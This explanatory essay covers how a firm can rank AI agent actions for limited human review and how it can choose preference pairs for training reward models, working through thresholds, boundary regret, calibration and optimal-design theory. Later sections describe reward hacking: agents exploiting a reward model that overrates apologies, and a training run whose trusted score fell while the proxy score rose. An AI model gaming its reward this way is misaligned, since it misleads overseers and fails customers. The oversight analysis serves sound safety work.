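If all reviews take equally long, the firm meets the expected-harm criterion by reviewing the actions where review would prevent the most expected harm until the budget runs out. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) proves this for cases where the expected harm one review prevents doesn't depend on which other actions are reviewed. Returns then diminish because the reviews that prevent the most harm come first.

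### An allow-or-block example

Suppose the system must either allow or block each action that an agent proposes. Allowing a dangerous action gives a loss of 50, blocking a safe one gives a loss of 1, and correct decisions give no loss. (Turan's score for guards has the same 50-to-1 ratio.) If an action is dangerous with probability p, the expected loss is 50p for allowing it and 1 − p for blocking it. The two are equal at p = 1/51, or about 2 percent, so the system should block any action with a higher p.

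A perfect reviewer prevents the whole expected loss, which is the smaller of 50p and 1 − p. At p = 0.5, the system would block the action, and half of such blocks would be mistakes, so a review prevents an expected loss of 0.5. At p = 0.01, the system would allow the action, and one such action in a hundred would cause a loss of 50, so a review again prevents an expected loss of 0.5. The prevented loss is largest at p = 1/51, where it is 0.98.

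A fallible reviewer might flag 80 percent of dangerous actions and 10 percent of safe ones. At p = 0.01, a flag raises the probability of danger to 7.5 percent, and the system blocks the action. Without a flag, the probability falls to 0.2 percent, and the system allows it. The remaining expected loss is 0.1 from missed dangers (0.01 × 0.2 × 50) plus 0.099 from false alarms (0.99 × 0.1 × 1). The review therefore reduces the expected loss from 0.5 to 0.199, a reduction of about 0.30.

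At p = 0.5, a flag from the same reviewer raises the probability to 89 percent, and the absence of a flag lowers it to 18 percent. The firm learns a lot about the action, but 18 percent is still about nine times the threshold, so the system blocks it whatever the reviewer answers, and the review saves nothing.

| Danger probability p | Variance p(1 − p) | Saved by a perfect reviewer | Saved by the fallible reviewer |
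|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 1/51 | 0.019 | 0.98 | 0.69 |
| 0.05 | 0.048 | 0.95 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.090 | 0.10 | 0 |

The fallible reviewer is useful only when p lies between 1/401 and 9/109, or roughly 0.25 and 8.3 percent. Below that range the system allows the action even if the reviewer flags it, and above it the system blocks the action even if the reviewer clears it. Doctors use the same kind of limits to decide whether a diagnostic test is worth running. De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, call the lower limit the test threshold, below which the doctor should neither test nor treat, and the upper limit the test-treatment threshold, above which the doctor should treat without testing.

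All of this assumes that the system combines the reviewer's answer with its prior estimate. Many firms would let the reviewer decide instead. With the fallible reviewer at p = 0.5, that policy has an expected loss of 5.05, ten times the loss from blocking everything, because the reviewer lets a fifth of the dangerous actions through. Yu and colleagues analyze this arrangement and show that handing over a set of cases raises accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the model on those cases. In their test, the reviewer needed an accuracy of about 93 percent.

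So the firm needs error rates for its reviewers as well as its models. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) argued in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* that both can vary from case to case. A reviewer's rates may also worsen with fatigue. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) define the value of information as what an ideal decision-maker would gain from it, which is an upper limit on what a real team gains.

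### Why not send the most uncertain cases?

A common design sends people the cases where a model's confidence score falls in a middle range. In *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, Muric and Minton (2026) set two cutoffs on the score. The system accepts cases above the upper cutoff, rejects those below the lower one, and sends the rest to a reviewer.

Ranking actions by the variance p(1 − p) works well when both kinds of mistake do equal harm. The threshold is then 1/2, and the expected harm a perfect reviewer prevents is proportional to the smaller of p and 1 − p, which ranks actions in the same order as the variance.

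Ranking by prevented harm also works, in modified form, when the decision is a number and the loss is the squared error. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under a linear model, the value of asking a person about one aspect of a case is the variation in human answers that the AI's answers leave unexplained, multiplied by a measure of how strongly that variation predicts the outcome. If this measure is the same for every aspect, the firm can rank aspects by the unexplained variation alone.

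They tested this on conference papers, using ten aspects such as novelty and clarity to predict reviewers' overall scores. Human input on three well-chosen aspects gave predictions nearly as accurate as input on all ten. Choosing aspects by importance alone, or by how far the AI and human scores disagreed, did substantially worse. (A language model had extracted the "human" aspect scores from existing reviews, so the absolute accuracy is probably flattering.)

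Reviewing the most uncertain actions first works poorly when allowing a harmful action is 50 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. Suppose 100 actions are waiting at each of the six probabilities in the table, and staff have time for 100 reviews. If each blocked harmless action counts as one unit of harm, reviewing the most uncertain actions, at p = 0.5, prevents 50 units with a perfect reviewer and none with the fallible reviewer. Reviewing the actions at p = 1/51 prevents 98 and 69 units. Choosing at random would prevent about 51 and 22, so with the fallible reviewer, uncertainty-first is much worse than random selection. Reviewing the most dangerous-looking actions first is no better, since the system already blocks them.

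Ranking by risk can also be misleading when a reviewer can spot an error but can't repair it. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a test set of 720 answers, half of them wrong, and allowed 144 reviews. Ranking by estimated risk and ranking by risk × repairability × severity both directed almost every review to a wrong answer, but the first found about 43 errors that the available evidence could fix and the second about 102. Some of that advantage came from the test's design, because the type of error largely determined both the repairability score and whether a repair counted. The second ranking also left more severity-weighted error unreviewed, since some of the most serious errors were hard to fix.

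A model can also be wrong without appearing uncertain. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) compares ways of choosing which financial answers people should check. When people could review a fifth of the answers, a detector trained on the model's internal activity caught a larger share of the errors than the model's own estimate of whether it was right. The difference was 7.5 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 12 points for Gemma-2-9B. For Llama-3.1-8B, whose outputs were already informative, the detector did no better than a combination of output signals.

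### Boundary regret

In *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, Shah, Mandal and Azhar turn the value of a review into a score for ranking cases. They start from boundary regret, which is how much worse it would be, once the reviewer has answered, to keep the model's original choice than to switch to the best one. It is zero if the original choice is still best. The name comes from the boundary between beliefs that favor one action and beliefs that favor another.

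In the example at p = 0.01, the system originally chooses to allow the action. If the fallible reviewer flags it, allowing it has an expected loss of 3.74 and blocking it has an expected loss of 0.93, so the boundary regret is 2.81. If the reviewer doesn't flag it, the regret is zero. The reviewer flags the action 10.7 percent of the time, so the average regret is 0.107 × 2.81 = 0.30, the same value as before.

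Shah and colleagues prove that the two calculations always agree when there are finitely many actions, and a proof checker confirmed the result. The proof uses the fact that the possible updated beliefs average out to the original belief. The original choice therefore has the same expected loss whether or not the review takes place, so any saving must come from answers that make the system switch to a different action.

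They present this as a form of a classical result. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (De Lara and Gossner, 2019) shows that information has positive value exactly when it can make a previously best action no longer best, and that it is most valuable when the decision-maker is indifferent between options, which in the example is at the point 1/51. For choices that shift gradually, such as staffing levels, the paper shows that the value grows roughly with the square of the change in belief, which fits Ye and colleagues' argument for using variance there.

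Shah and colleagues tested the score on chest X-rays. They paired an image classifier with five radiologists, each of whom had judged 500 images for five conditions, such as fluid around the lungs. This gave 25 reader-task pairs, with about 350 images each for evaluation. They took the majority vote of the other four radiologists as the truth. They scored decisions under three reward settings, which penalized both errors equally, a missed disease five times as much as a false alarm, and a false alarm five times as much as a missed disease. The corresponding thresholds are 1/2, 1/6 and 5/6.

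The first analysis tested whether, within each pair, the images on which the radiologist's answer most improved the prediction also had the highest boundary regret. It used the same classifier, readers and images under three weightings of misses and false alarms. When the two errors were weighted equally, the correlation across images was positive in all 25 pairs and averaged 0.48. When misses were weighted more heavily, the average was about zero. When false alarms were weighted more heavily, 18 of the 25 pairs had no case in which the radiologist's answer would change the decision. Among the tenth of images where reader and classifier disagreed most, 97 percent had zero boundary regret.

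They then let each ranking method choose 5, 10, 20 or 50 percent of the images for review. Here is the average gain in reward per image, compared with no review, at a budget of 20 percent:

| Ranking method | Equal costs | Misses cost 5 times more | False alarms cost 5 times more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary regret | 0.1638 | 0.1914 | 0.0025 |
| Closeness to the threshold | 0.1438 | 0.1889 | 0.0029 |
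| Model uncertainty | 0.1438 | 0.1486 | 0.0000 |
| Expected improvement in prediction | 0.0915 | 0.1286 | 0.0000 |
| Learned rule for deferring to people | 0.0697 | 0.1879 | 0.0017 |
| Random | 0.0761 | 0.1089 | 0.0006 |

With equal costs, boundary regret had the highest average gain at every budget. It beat closeness to the threshold, a simpler score that uses the costs but not the reader's likely answer, in 20 of 25 pairs at the smallest budget and in all 25 at the largest. Closeness and uncertainty have identical results in the equal-cost column because they rank cases in the same order when the threshold is 1/2.

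When misses were harmful, boundary regret and closeness tied in most pairs at budgets up to 20 percent, and closeness was slightly ahead at 50 percent. When false alarms were harmful, there was almost nothing to gain, and neither method had a systematic advantage. In a wider check with six classifiers, eight radiologists and 240 pairs, boundary regret had a clearer lead when misses were harmful (0.156 against 0.125 at the 20 percent budget), but it still had no lead when false alarms were harmful.

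A firm could reasonably start by ranking cases by closeness to the threshold, which needs no model of the reviewers, and switch to boundary regret if many of its cases lie near the threshold. It shouldn't put much weight on the size of the gains, because this classifier made many errors that reviewers could correct. Under equal costs, even randomly chosen reviews produced about 38 extra correct decisions per 100 images reviewed. Part of the lead over the learned rule also came from using a weak version of that rule. Replacing it with a small decision tree closed 80 to 91 percent of the gap under equal costs.

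### Probabilities near a low threshold

The ranking assumes calibrated probabilities, meaning that among actions given a 2 percent chance of danger, about 2 percent are dangerous. If allowing a dangerous action does 50 times as much harm as blocking a safe one, the fallible reviewer is useful only when the probability of danger is between 0.25 and 8.3 percent, so small errors in probability can wrongly place an action inside or outside that range.

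AI agents' estimates of their own success are much rougher than that. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had agents judge finished code changes for 100 programming tasks. Those built on GPT-5.2 Codex predicted a 73 percent success rate on average, but the real rate was 35 percent. A standard statistical correction nearly eliminated the average error, but the corrected estimates still hardly distinguished successes from failures. If every action gets a probability near the average, the firm can rank actions only by the damages.

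Training can make a model's stated confidence more accurate. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small model for confidence that matched the eventual result of household tasks in a text game. Its calibration error, the typical gap between stated confidence and actual success, fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, but 0.12 is still about six times the threshold of 1/51.

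A detector can also be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated within a category. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) describes a detector of AI alignment failures whose probabilities looked accurate on its pooled benchmarks. Within a typical benchmark, the average probability was off by 12.5 percentage points, although the detector still ranked cases well. A firm's detector could similarly be accurate across all actions but badly wrong about payments.

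Shah and colleagues tested this kind of error in simulations with known answers. They multiplied or divided the odds behind one belief by about 2.7. In one simulation, about half of the cases where a review had no value then received a positive score. In another, where a safe option was always best, 23 to 40 percent of such cases did.

Ranking errors more accurately doesn't necessarily reduce the average cost. Yu and colleagues predicted whether the Columbia River would be too warm for salmon, and assigned a cost of 100 to a missed warm day, 3 to a false alarm and 1 to an expert review. Their estimator, which combined six signals, was slightly better than model confidence at identifying the model's mistakes. Yet its average cost was 0.567 a day, compared with 0.416 for a standard rule based on confidence. For days that the model classified as safe, the estimator had to determine whether the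 chance of error was above 1 percent, and it was trained on only about 100 errors.

When the system was also applied to ten other river stations, a safeguard correctly detected that the conditions were unfamiliar and sent every case to a person. Full review had the lowest cost at eight of those stations, but only when reviews were perfect and unlimited. A firm with a fixed budget would still have to decide which unfamiliar cases to review first.

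### Harm values that people dispute

The 50-to-1 ratio sets both the threshold and the ranking, and people may disagree about it. De Rooij and colleagues reviewed studies that asked how likely tuberculosis must be before a doctor should treat without further tests. Calculations based on the harms of the disease and the treatment put this threshold at about 2 to 3 percent, but most doctors said they wouldn't treat below 20 to 50 percent.

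A threshold of t means that a missed case counts (1 − t)/t times as much as an unnecessary treatment. The calculated thresholds imply ratios of roughly 32 to 49, and the doctors' own thresholds imply ratios of 1 to 4. The doctors' estimates of the separate risks also gave low thresholds when put into the formula, so those estimates were not the main source of the gap. One explanation is that doctors mind harm they cause more than harm they allow. A firm that asks its staff separately for such a ratio and for a blocking threshold could easily get two incompatible policies.

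Raters also disagree about AI outputs, often about the most important ones. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), mental health experts disagreed most about responses concerning suicide and self-harm. *AI Harmonics* (2025) suggests using only the order of harms, because people can agree that injury is worse than financial loss without agreeing how much worse. But ranking cases by the harm a review would prevent requires an estimate of how much worse. If we know only that wrongly allowing an action is worse than wrongly blocking it, it could be 2 times as bad or 200 times as bad, and the threshold for blocking could be a 33 percent or a 0.5 percent chance of harm.

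Shah and colleagues tested how a wrong harm ratio affects the ranking by ranking X-rays as though both mistakes were equally harmful, then scoring the results with misses counted as five times as harmful. At budgets up to 20 percent, the wrong ranking and the right one selected none of the same images. Combined with their main results, the figures imply that the wrong ranking achieved about 65 percent of the available gain at the 20 percent budget. At a budget of 50 percent, it gained about 0.21 per image, less than the 0.27 from picking images at random.

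One response is to check how much the answer depends on the ratio. Medical statisticians do this with decision curve analysis, which plots a model's benefit across a range of preferences instead of assuming one. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) recommend choosing the model with the highest benefit across the whole reasonable range in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*.

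The firm can do something similar for individual actions. With the fallible reviewer, a ratio of 5 makes reviews useful between 2.4 and 47 percent, and a ratio of 50 makes them useful between 0.25 and 8.3 percent. Actions between 2.4 and 8.3 percent are worth reviewing under either ratio, so staff could start there while managers debate the ratio. If one manager says 5 and another says 500, the useful ranges don't overlap, so no choice of reviews will suit both.

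### Harms that don't add up

The criterion also adds up losses across actions. Say a theft needs three steps, each waiting for approval, and there is a 1.5 percent chance that the agent is attempting it. If the firm assigns the full loss of 50 to each step, a perfect review of any one of them appears to save 0.75. All three go near the top of the queue, with an apparent total saving of 2.25. But stopping any one step prevents the theft, so the real total is 0.75, and two of the three reviews are wasted. The sum can also be too low, as when two bad payments together overdraw an account that neither would overdraw alone. The proof that the firm should take the largest savings first doesn't cover either case.

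Adding up different kinds of harm requires an exchange rate between them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to estimate the severity of AI harms in ten areas, including physical injury, financial loss, privacy and democratic norms. Even with good estimates in every area, a firm would still need to decide how many privacy breaches equal one injury. A sum also treats one loss of a million dollars the same as a million losses of one dollar, though the firm might survive only the second. A tail average, which includes only the worst outcomes, would distinguish them.

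### Catastrophes with guessed probabilities

The firm can estimate the probability of common failures from past reviews. It has no such record for an event that has never happened, so any probability it assigns comes from an argument that could be wrong.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, work out what follows. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

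P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A)

An analysis that puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if the analysis is sound. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the analysis has a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it does, the overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the original figure. Nearly all of that probability comes from the two rough guesses. For an action that could do a billion dollars of damage, the expected loss rises from $1 to about $1,000, which could move the action from the bottom of the review queue to the top.

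*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that vague and contested probabilities are normal in risk management. People who must choose have nothing better to work with, and doing nothing is also a choice. This is a good reason to include catastrophes in the calculation, but it doesn't show that the resulting ranking deserves much trust.

The firm can at least ask whether the chance of disaster is above a threshold, which is easier than estimating the chance itself. Suppose the least valuable review in today's budget saves 20 dollars. If reviewers are perfect, an action that could cost a million dollars, and that the system would otherwise allow, should take that review's place when its chance of disaster is above one in 50,000. Staff may be able to agree on whether the chance is above that threshold without agreeing on a number. If their guesses range from one in a thousand to one in ten million,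 they won't agree, and the expected-harm criterion can't settle whether to review the action.

### People who lose review

Shah and colleagues warn that a ranking built on a wrong or contested reward can take human review away from whole groups of people. They recommend checking which groups lose it.

The allow-or-block example shows how this could happen. Suppose a bank's system has little data on customers who have just moved to the country, so it assigns each of their payments a 50 percent chance of fraud and blocks them all. With the fallible reviewer, reviewing any of these payments has a value of zero, so no person ever looks at one. Uncertainty-first ranking would put these payments first.

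The 50 percent figure may be wrong. If the true rate of fraud were 3 percent, the system should still block these payments by default, but each review would save 0.57 and most of the customers would get their payments through. The bank won't find this out from its reviews, because the formula values a review only for its effect on the payment in question, not for correcting the fraud estimate. Reviewing a few of these payments at random would give the bank evidence about the true rate, but it would mean doing some reviews that the ranking scores as worthless.

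## Choosing which comparisons to label for a reward model

Reviews can also teach a model what people want. Suppose the firm wants its agents to write better replies to customers. Staff can't write a formula for a good reply, but they can read two drafts and say which is better. The firm trains a reward model on those choices, so that it gives high scores to the kind of reply staff choose, and then trains the agents to write replies that score highly. Researchers call this process reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

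Each review is now a comparison of two drafts. Drafts are easy to generate, so the firm might have a million pairs but only 1,000 labels. Which pairs it should label depends on whether it wants accurate scores for every possible reply, accurate scores for the replies its agents usually write, or better agents at the end.

### How comparisons become scores

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model of choice, which dates from 1952. If replies A and B have scores r_A and r_B, a reviewer prefers A with probability

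1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Two replies with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being preferred by staff. A reply that leads by one point has a 73 percent chance, and one that leads by three points has a 95 percent chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the staff's actual choices as probable as possible. Adding ten points to every reply's score changes none of the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between scores.

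A language model represents each reply as a list of numbers, its features. The simplest reward model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that fitting such a model to a reviewer's choices between pairs of replies is logistic regression on the difference between their features. If two replies differ only in politeness, the reviewer's choice is evidence only about the politeness weight.

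Write z for the list of feature differences in a pair. If all labels are equally noisy and the model is linear, the information matrix is

M = Σ z zᵀ

where the sum runs over the labeled pairs. M is a square table. The entry in row i and column j adds up the difference in feature i times the difference in feature j. For any direction v, meaning any mixture of features, vᵀMv gives the total squared amount by which the labeled pairs differed in that direction. A large value means that the labels contain a lot of evidence about it. A value of zero means that they contain none, and a thousand more labels on the same pairs wouldn't help.

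Up to a factor of the noise variance σ², the diagonal entries of M⁻¹ are the variances of the estimated weights, and zᵀM⁻¹z is the variance of the predicted score difference for a pair z. This extends σ²/n to many features. If every pair differed in only one feature, by one unit, M would be diagonal, and its diagonal entries would be the number of labels for each feature.

M depends on which pairs staff label and not on what they answer, so the firm can compare allocations before anyone starts work. But M can be large, since the language model LLaMA 7B produces 4,096 features per reply, according to Liu and colleagues. A thousand labels can cover at most 1,000 directions, which leaves at least 3,096 with no evidence. In practice, researchers compress the features or add a small constant to M so that they can invert it.

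### Four designs and a two-direction example

Statisticians call such an allocation a design, meaning the share of the labels that each pair gets. Four common designs each minimize a different quantity.

| Design | What it minimizes | In terms of M |
|---|---|---|
| A-optimal | The sum of the variances of the estimated weights | Trace of M⁻¹ |
| D-optimal | The volume of the confidence region around the weights | Determinant of M⁻¹ |
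| G-optimal | The largest prediction variance of any pair | Maximum of zᵀM⁻¹z |
| Prediction-averaged | The average prediction variance over expected use | Average of zᵀM⁻¹z |

The A-optimal design applies the total-uncertainty criterion to the weights, and the prediction-averaged design applies a weighted version of that criterion to the scores. The G-optimal design applies the worst-category criterion to pairs instead of categories.

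Suppose replies differ only in clarity and tone, and every available pair differs by one unit in one of them. In deployment, 90 percent of the reward model's choices depend on clarity and 10 percent on tone. If the noise variance is 1 and a fraction *a* of the labels goes to clarity, the prediction variance is 1/*a* for clarity and 1/(1 − *a*) for tone. These variances and the figures below are scaled to a single label, so with 1,000 labels each would be a thousand times smaller.

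| Clarity / tone | Variance, clarity | Variance, tone | Average in use | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 75 / 25 | 1.33 | 4 | 1.6 | 4 |
| 90 / 10 | 1.11 | 10 | 2 | 10 |

The A-, D- and G-optimal designs are all even splits here. The prediction-averaged design is a 75/25 split, the same as Neyman allocation with importance weights, because the square roots of 0.9 and 0.1 are in the ratio 3 to 1. Compared with the even split, it lowers the average variance by a fifth and doubles the worst-case variance.

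Dividing labels in proportion to use is a poor way to reduce average variance. The 90/10 split has the same average variance as the even split, and its worst variance is five times as large. The 75/25 split requires a reasonably good forecast of use, because the even split would have the lower average variance if clarity mattered in fewer than three quarters of the choices.

### The Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem

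The D- and G-optimal designs agree in the example because of a theorem that Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1960. In a linear model with constant noise, a design minimizes the volume of the confidence region if and only if it minimizes the largest prediction variance. At such a design, the largest variance equals d, the number of features. With two features it is 2, as in the first row of the table.

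For any design, the average of the pairs' prediction variances, weighted by each pair's share of the labels, is d, so the largest variance can't be below d. A pair's prediction variance is the rate at which extra labels on that pair raise the logarithm of the determinant of M. At the D-optimal design, no pair can have a rate above d, or the firm could shrink the confidence region further by moving labels to that pair. The largest variance at this design is therefore exactly d.

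The theorem is useful because the volume is a smooth function, which standard software can minimize more easily than a maximum over a million pairs. In *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024) extended the theorem from single items to ranked lists of answers and used the result to build an algorithm called Dope. They also showed that with d features, some optimal design uses at most d(d + 1)/2 different lists (78 for 12 features), however many lists there are.

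The equivalence does not hold when some labels are noisier than others, which is always the case under the Bradley–Terry model. If reviewers prefer one reply with probability m, the information in a label on that pair is proportional to m(1 − m). This product is 0.25 when the replies score equally and 0.045 when one scores three points higher, because reviewers then nearly always choose the same reply.

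Suppose the clarity pairs are close to ties and the tone pairs are three points apart. The D-optimal split is still 50/50, and the worst variance is 44 divided by the total number of labels. The G-optimal split gives 85 percent of the labels to tone, which lowers the 44 to 26. The D-optimal design still minimizes the maximum of a quantity, which is now each pair's variance multiplied by the information in one of its labels.

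Since m depends on the weights that the firm is trying to learn, the firm faces the same circular problem as with unknown failure rates. Several designs from 2024, including Dope, avoid this problem with a linear approximation. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2024) criticized them because the approximation means they may not be optimal under Bradley–Terry. The paper's method updates its estimates as labels arrive. It also chooses who should label each pair, because a reviewer who is reliable on economics may be poor on music.

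The theorem also covers only the worst error across questions, and Mukherjee and colleagues left the average for future work. To show that uniform sampling can do badly, they describe a set of questions in which only one has an answer with a certain feature. With 1,000 questions and 1,000 labels, uniform sampling gives that question about one label, and the D-optimal design gives it 500. If all the questions are equally common in use, the prediction-averaged design gives it 31. Giving it no labels would be a mistake under any of these criteria, but only the worst-case criterion justifies giving it half.

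### From accurate scores to better behavior

All four designs measure errors in weights or scores, but the firm's customers see only replies. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) made this point about robots in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*. A user compares two paths, such as two ways for a car to pass another, and the robot estimates weights for how much the user cares about features of the path. Earlier methods chose questions to reduce uncertainty about those weights. But many different weights can lead to the same best path, and a question that only tells such weights apart is wasted. When Wilde and colleagues drew 3,000 random sets of weights for a driving task, the errors in the weights were spread evenly, while the errors in the resulting paths clustered around a few values.

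Their alternative uses regret, which they measure as a ratio of costs. For any two sets of weights consistent with the answers so far, they compute how much worse the best path for one would be if the other were true, do the same in reverse, and add the results. They show the user the pair of paths with the largest total, so the answer rules out a high-regret mistake. In simulations, this learned the preferred behavior from fewer questions than a leading method based on uncertainty about the weights. The questions were also easier to answer, because paths with high regret look clearly different.

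The 2024 work on language models moved part of the way in this direction. *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) judged a set of labels by the regret of the reply the reward model would pick, but took that regret at the worst prompt. Its upper and lower bounds on this regret match up to constant and logarithmic factors. The paper also explains why comparing the two best replies can be a poor use of a label. If the replies have nearly the same features, z is close to zero and the label adds almost nothing to M. A comparison with a worse but different reply gives more information, and customers don't see the worse reply.

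In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) extend optimal design to tasks with many steps, where people compare whole sequences of actions. Their algorithm draws reward weights at random from the plausible range, trains a policy (the rule a system uses to choose actions) on those weights, and collects the policy's behavior. It then picks an informative batch of pairs for people to label. They prove bounds on how far the final policy falls short of the best one.

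A simpler change is to ask whether a label could alter which reply the reward model ranks first. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, note that the D- and G-optimal designs look only at how wide the confidence intervals are. Suppose the estimated score difference is 3 ± 2 for one pair and 0.25 ± 0.75 for another. The first interval is wider, but it lies entirely above zero, so the ranking is settled. The second includes zero. Zhao and Jun's rule labels the pair with the largest value of

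margin of error − |estimated difference|

which is −1 for the first pair and 0.5 for the second. In a constructed case with d independent directions, where one has a small true difference ε and the others have a difference of 1, their rule needs on the order of d + 1/ε² labels to rank every pair correctly. A G-optimal rule needs on the order of d/ε². With 100 directions and ε = 0.1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, that is 200 labels against 10,000.

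However, this goal counts every wrong ranking equally, even though mistakes on near-ties do the least harm. The firm may not care which of two almost equally good replies its agents send. Zhao and Jun leave open how the accuracy of the reward model affects the system the firm trains with it.

### A criterion for the final policy

*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) answers its title question for one training method, direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It makes preferred replies more probable, relative to rejected ones, than they were before training. The change in a reply's probability acts as its score.

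They judge the trained model by its average true reward minus a penalty, β times the KL divergence from the original model. KL divergence measures how far the reply probabilities have moved, and a larger β keeps the trained model closer to where it started. The shortfall is how much lower this total is than the best achievable. To make it small, they choose the design that minimizes

tr(I Σ⁻¹)

Here Σ corresponds to M, averaged per label. The matrix I is the Fisher information of the policy, which measures how strongly the reply probabilities respond to each parameter. The trace adds up the estimation variances, weighting each by how much its parameter affects what the model writes. If the diagonal entries of I were 0.9 and 0.1 in the clarity-and-tone example, the criterion would be 0.9/a + 0.1/(1 − a), and the best split would again be 75/25. The criterion therefore gives a prediction-averaged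 design whose weights come from the policy's behavior.

Han and colleagues prove that, when the number of labels n is large enough, DPO's shortfall is with high probability at most a constant times the trace divided by n. They also prove that, for any method using the same design, the shortfall averaged over a range of possible true rewards is at least β/2 times the trace divided by n. Both bounds are proportional to the trace, so it is the right quantity to minimize, up to constants.

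Those constants can hide large differences in how informative labels are. Σ leaves out the factor m(1 − m), so the criterion treats labels on near-ties and lopsided pairs as equally informative, although they differ more than fivefold when the lopsided pair is three points apart. The theorem also assumes that the design puts some labels on every relevant direction. The formula ensures this, because the trace grows without limit as the share of labels on any such direction approaches zero.

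The ideal design depends on the finished model, which doesn't exist yet, so Han and colleagues substitute the starting model. They prove that the loss from this substitution vanishes as the two models get closer. In simulations that fit the theory, with 200 prompts, 16 replies per prompt and 12 features, their design's shortfall was 4 to 44 percent smaller than Dope's and 58 to 61 percent smaller than that of another method, ActiveDPO. Sampling the replies the starting model was most likely to write did badly, much as the 90/10 split does in the example.

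They then tested the design on real language models. Using IMDb film reviews, they trained GPT-2-large to write positive text, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. In one test, they used the design to choose 175 of 1,000 prompts, each with two replies, and repeated the training 30 times. In another, they kept 175 prompts fixed, used the design to choose one pair from eight replies to each, and repeated the training 80 times. In both, the design achieved a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than taking the first 175 prompts or the first two replies.

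The larger test used 160,800 comparisons from Anthropic's dataset on helpful and harmless answers, with a model of 2.8 billion parameters. The design chose 50 percent of the pool (80,400 comparisons) in one run and 60 percent (96,480) in another. GPT-4.1 judged the trained models' answers to 500 test prompts against the answers people had preferred in the dataset. The models trained on the design's choices won more often at both budgets and all three levels of randomness in the answers.

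This is good evidence that the choice of pairs matters, but weaker evidence for this particular rule. On the real models, the baseline was always the first pairs in the list. If the order of the dataset is related to its content, a random sample might also have beaten that baseline. Labeling half the pool is also far from the firm's situation, where there are 1,000 labels for a million pairs. The IMDb tests are closer to that situation, but they used a 2019 model and a reward that a classifier could compute.

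### Why training finds the reward model's mistakes

The average-based designs assume that the firm knows which scores it will use. Training changes which scores those are, because it moves the agents toward whatever replies score highest. A reply can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it.

Suppose 100 kinds of reply are equally good. The reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points for 99 of them and 0.5 for the last, which has few labels. That last kind is 1 percent of the options, but it has the highest score about 31 percent of the time. When it does, its score is too high by more than half a point on average. Scores that are too low do less damage because the agents don't write those replies, though the firm may miss some good ones.

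*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as a gap between two distributions. People label replies from one version of the model, and training then produces a version that writes different replies, on which the reward model may be less accurate. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports a mundane error of this kind, in which a reward model accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The firm's agents could exploit that error by apologizing to every customer without fixing any of their problems.

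The damage may appear only after a period of real progress. In a medical training run in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the score used for training and a more trusted score rose together until about step 240. The trusted score then peaked at 31.2 percent and declined, while the training score kept rising to 72 percent. By step 600 the model was worse than at step 240. The training score came from a checklist, but earlier research found the same pattern with learned reward models.

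The clarity-and-tone example illustrates the case for worst-case coverage. The 90 percent figure described the old agents. Once training lets the agents trade clarity against tone, the relevant error is in comparing a clearer reply with a friendlier one. The variance of that error is the sum of the clarity and tone variances, which is 4 divided by the number of labels for the even split and 5.33 divided by the number of labels for the 75/25 split. If the friendlier reply is really 0.3 points worse and the firm has 100 labels, the reward model ranks it first with probability 6.7 percent after the even split and 9.7 percent after the 75/25 split.

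A G-optimal design minimizes the maximum prediction variance only over the pairs that the firm included as candidates. If none of the candidate drafts contains a string of apologies, that maximum doesn't account for such drafts. More labels also can't correct the reviewers' own errors. If staff prefer the more apologetic of two drafts, wider coverage will only measure that preference more precisely.

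### Coverage that the agents never use

Worst-case coverage is wasteful if the agents never write the replies that it protects. The KL penalty makes this a question of degree. Under the objective that Han and colleagues use, the best policy gives each reply a probability proportional to

original probability × e^(score / β)

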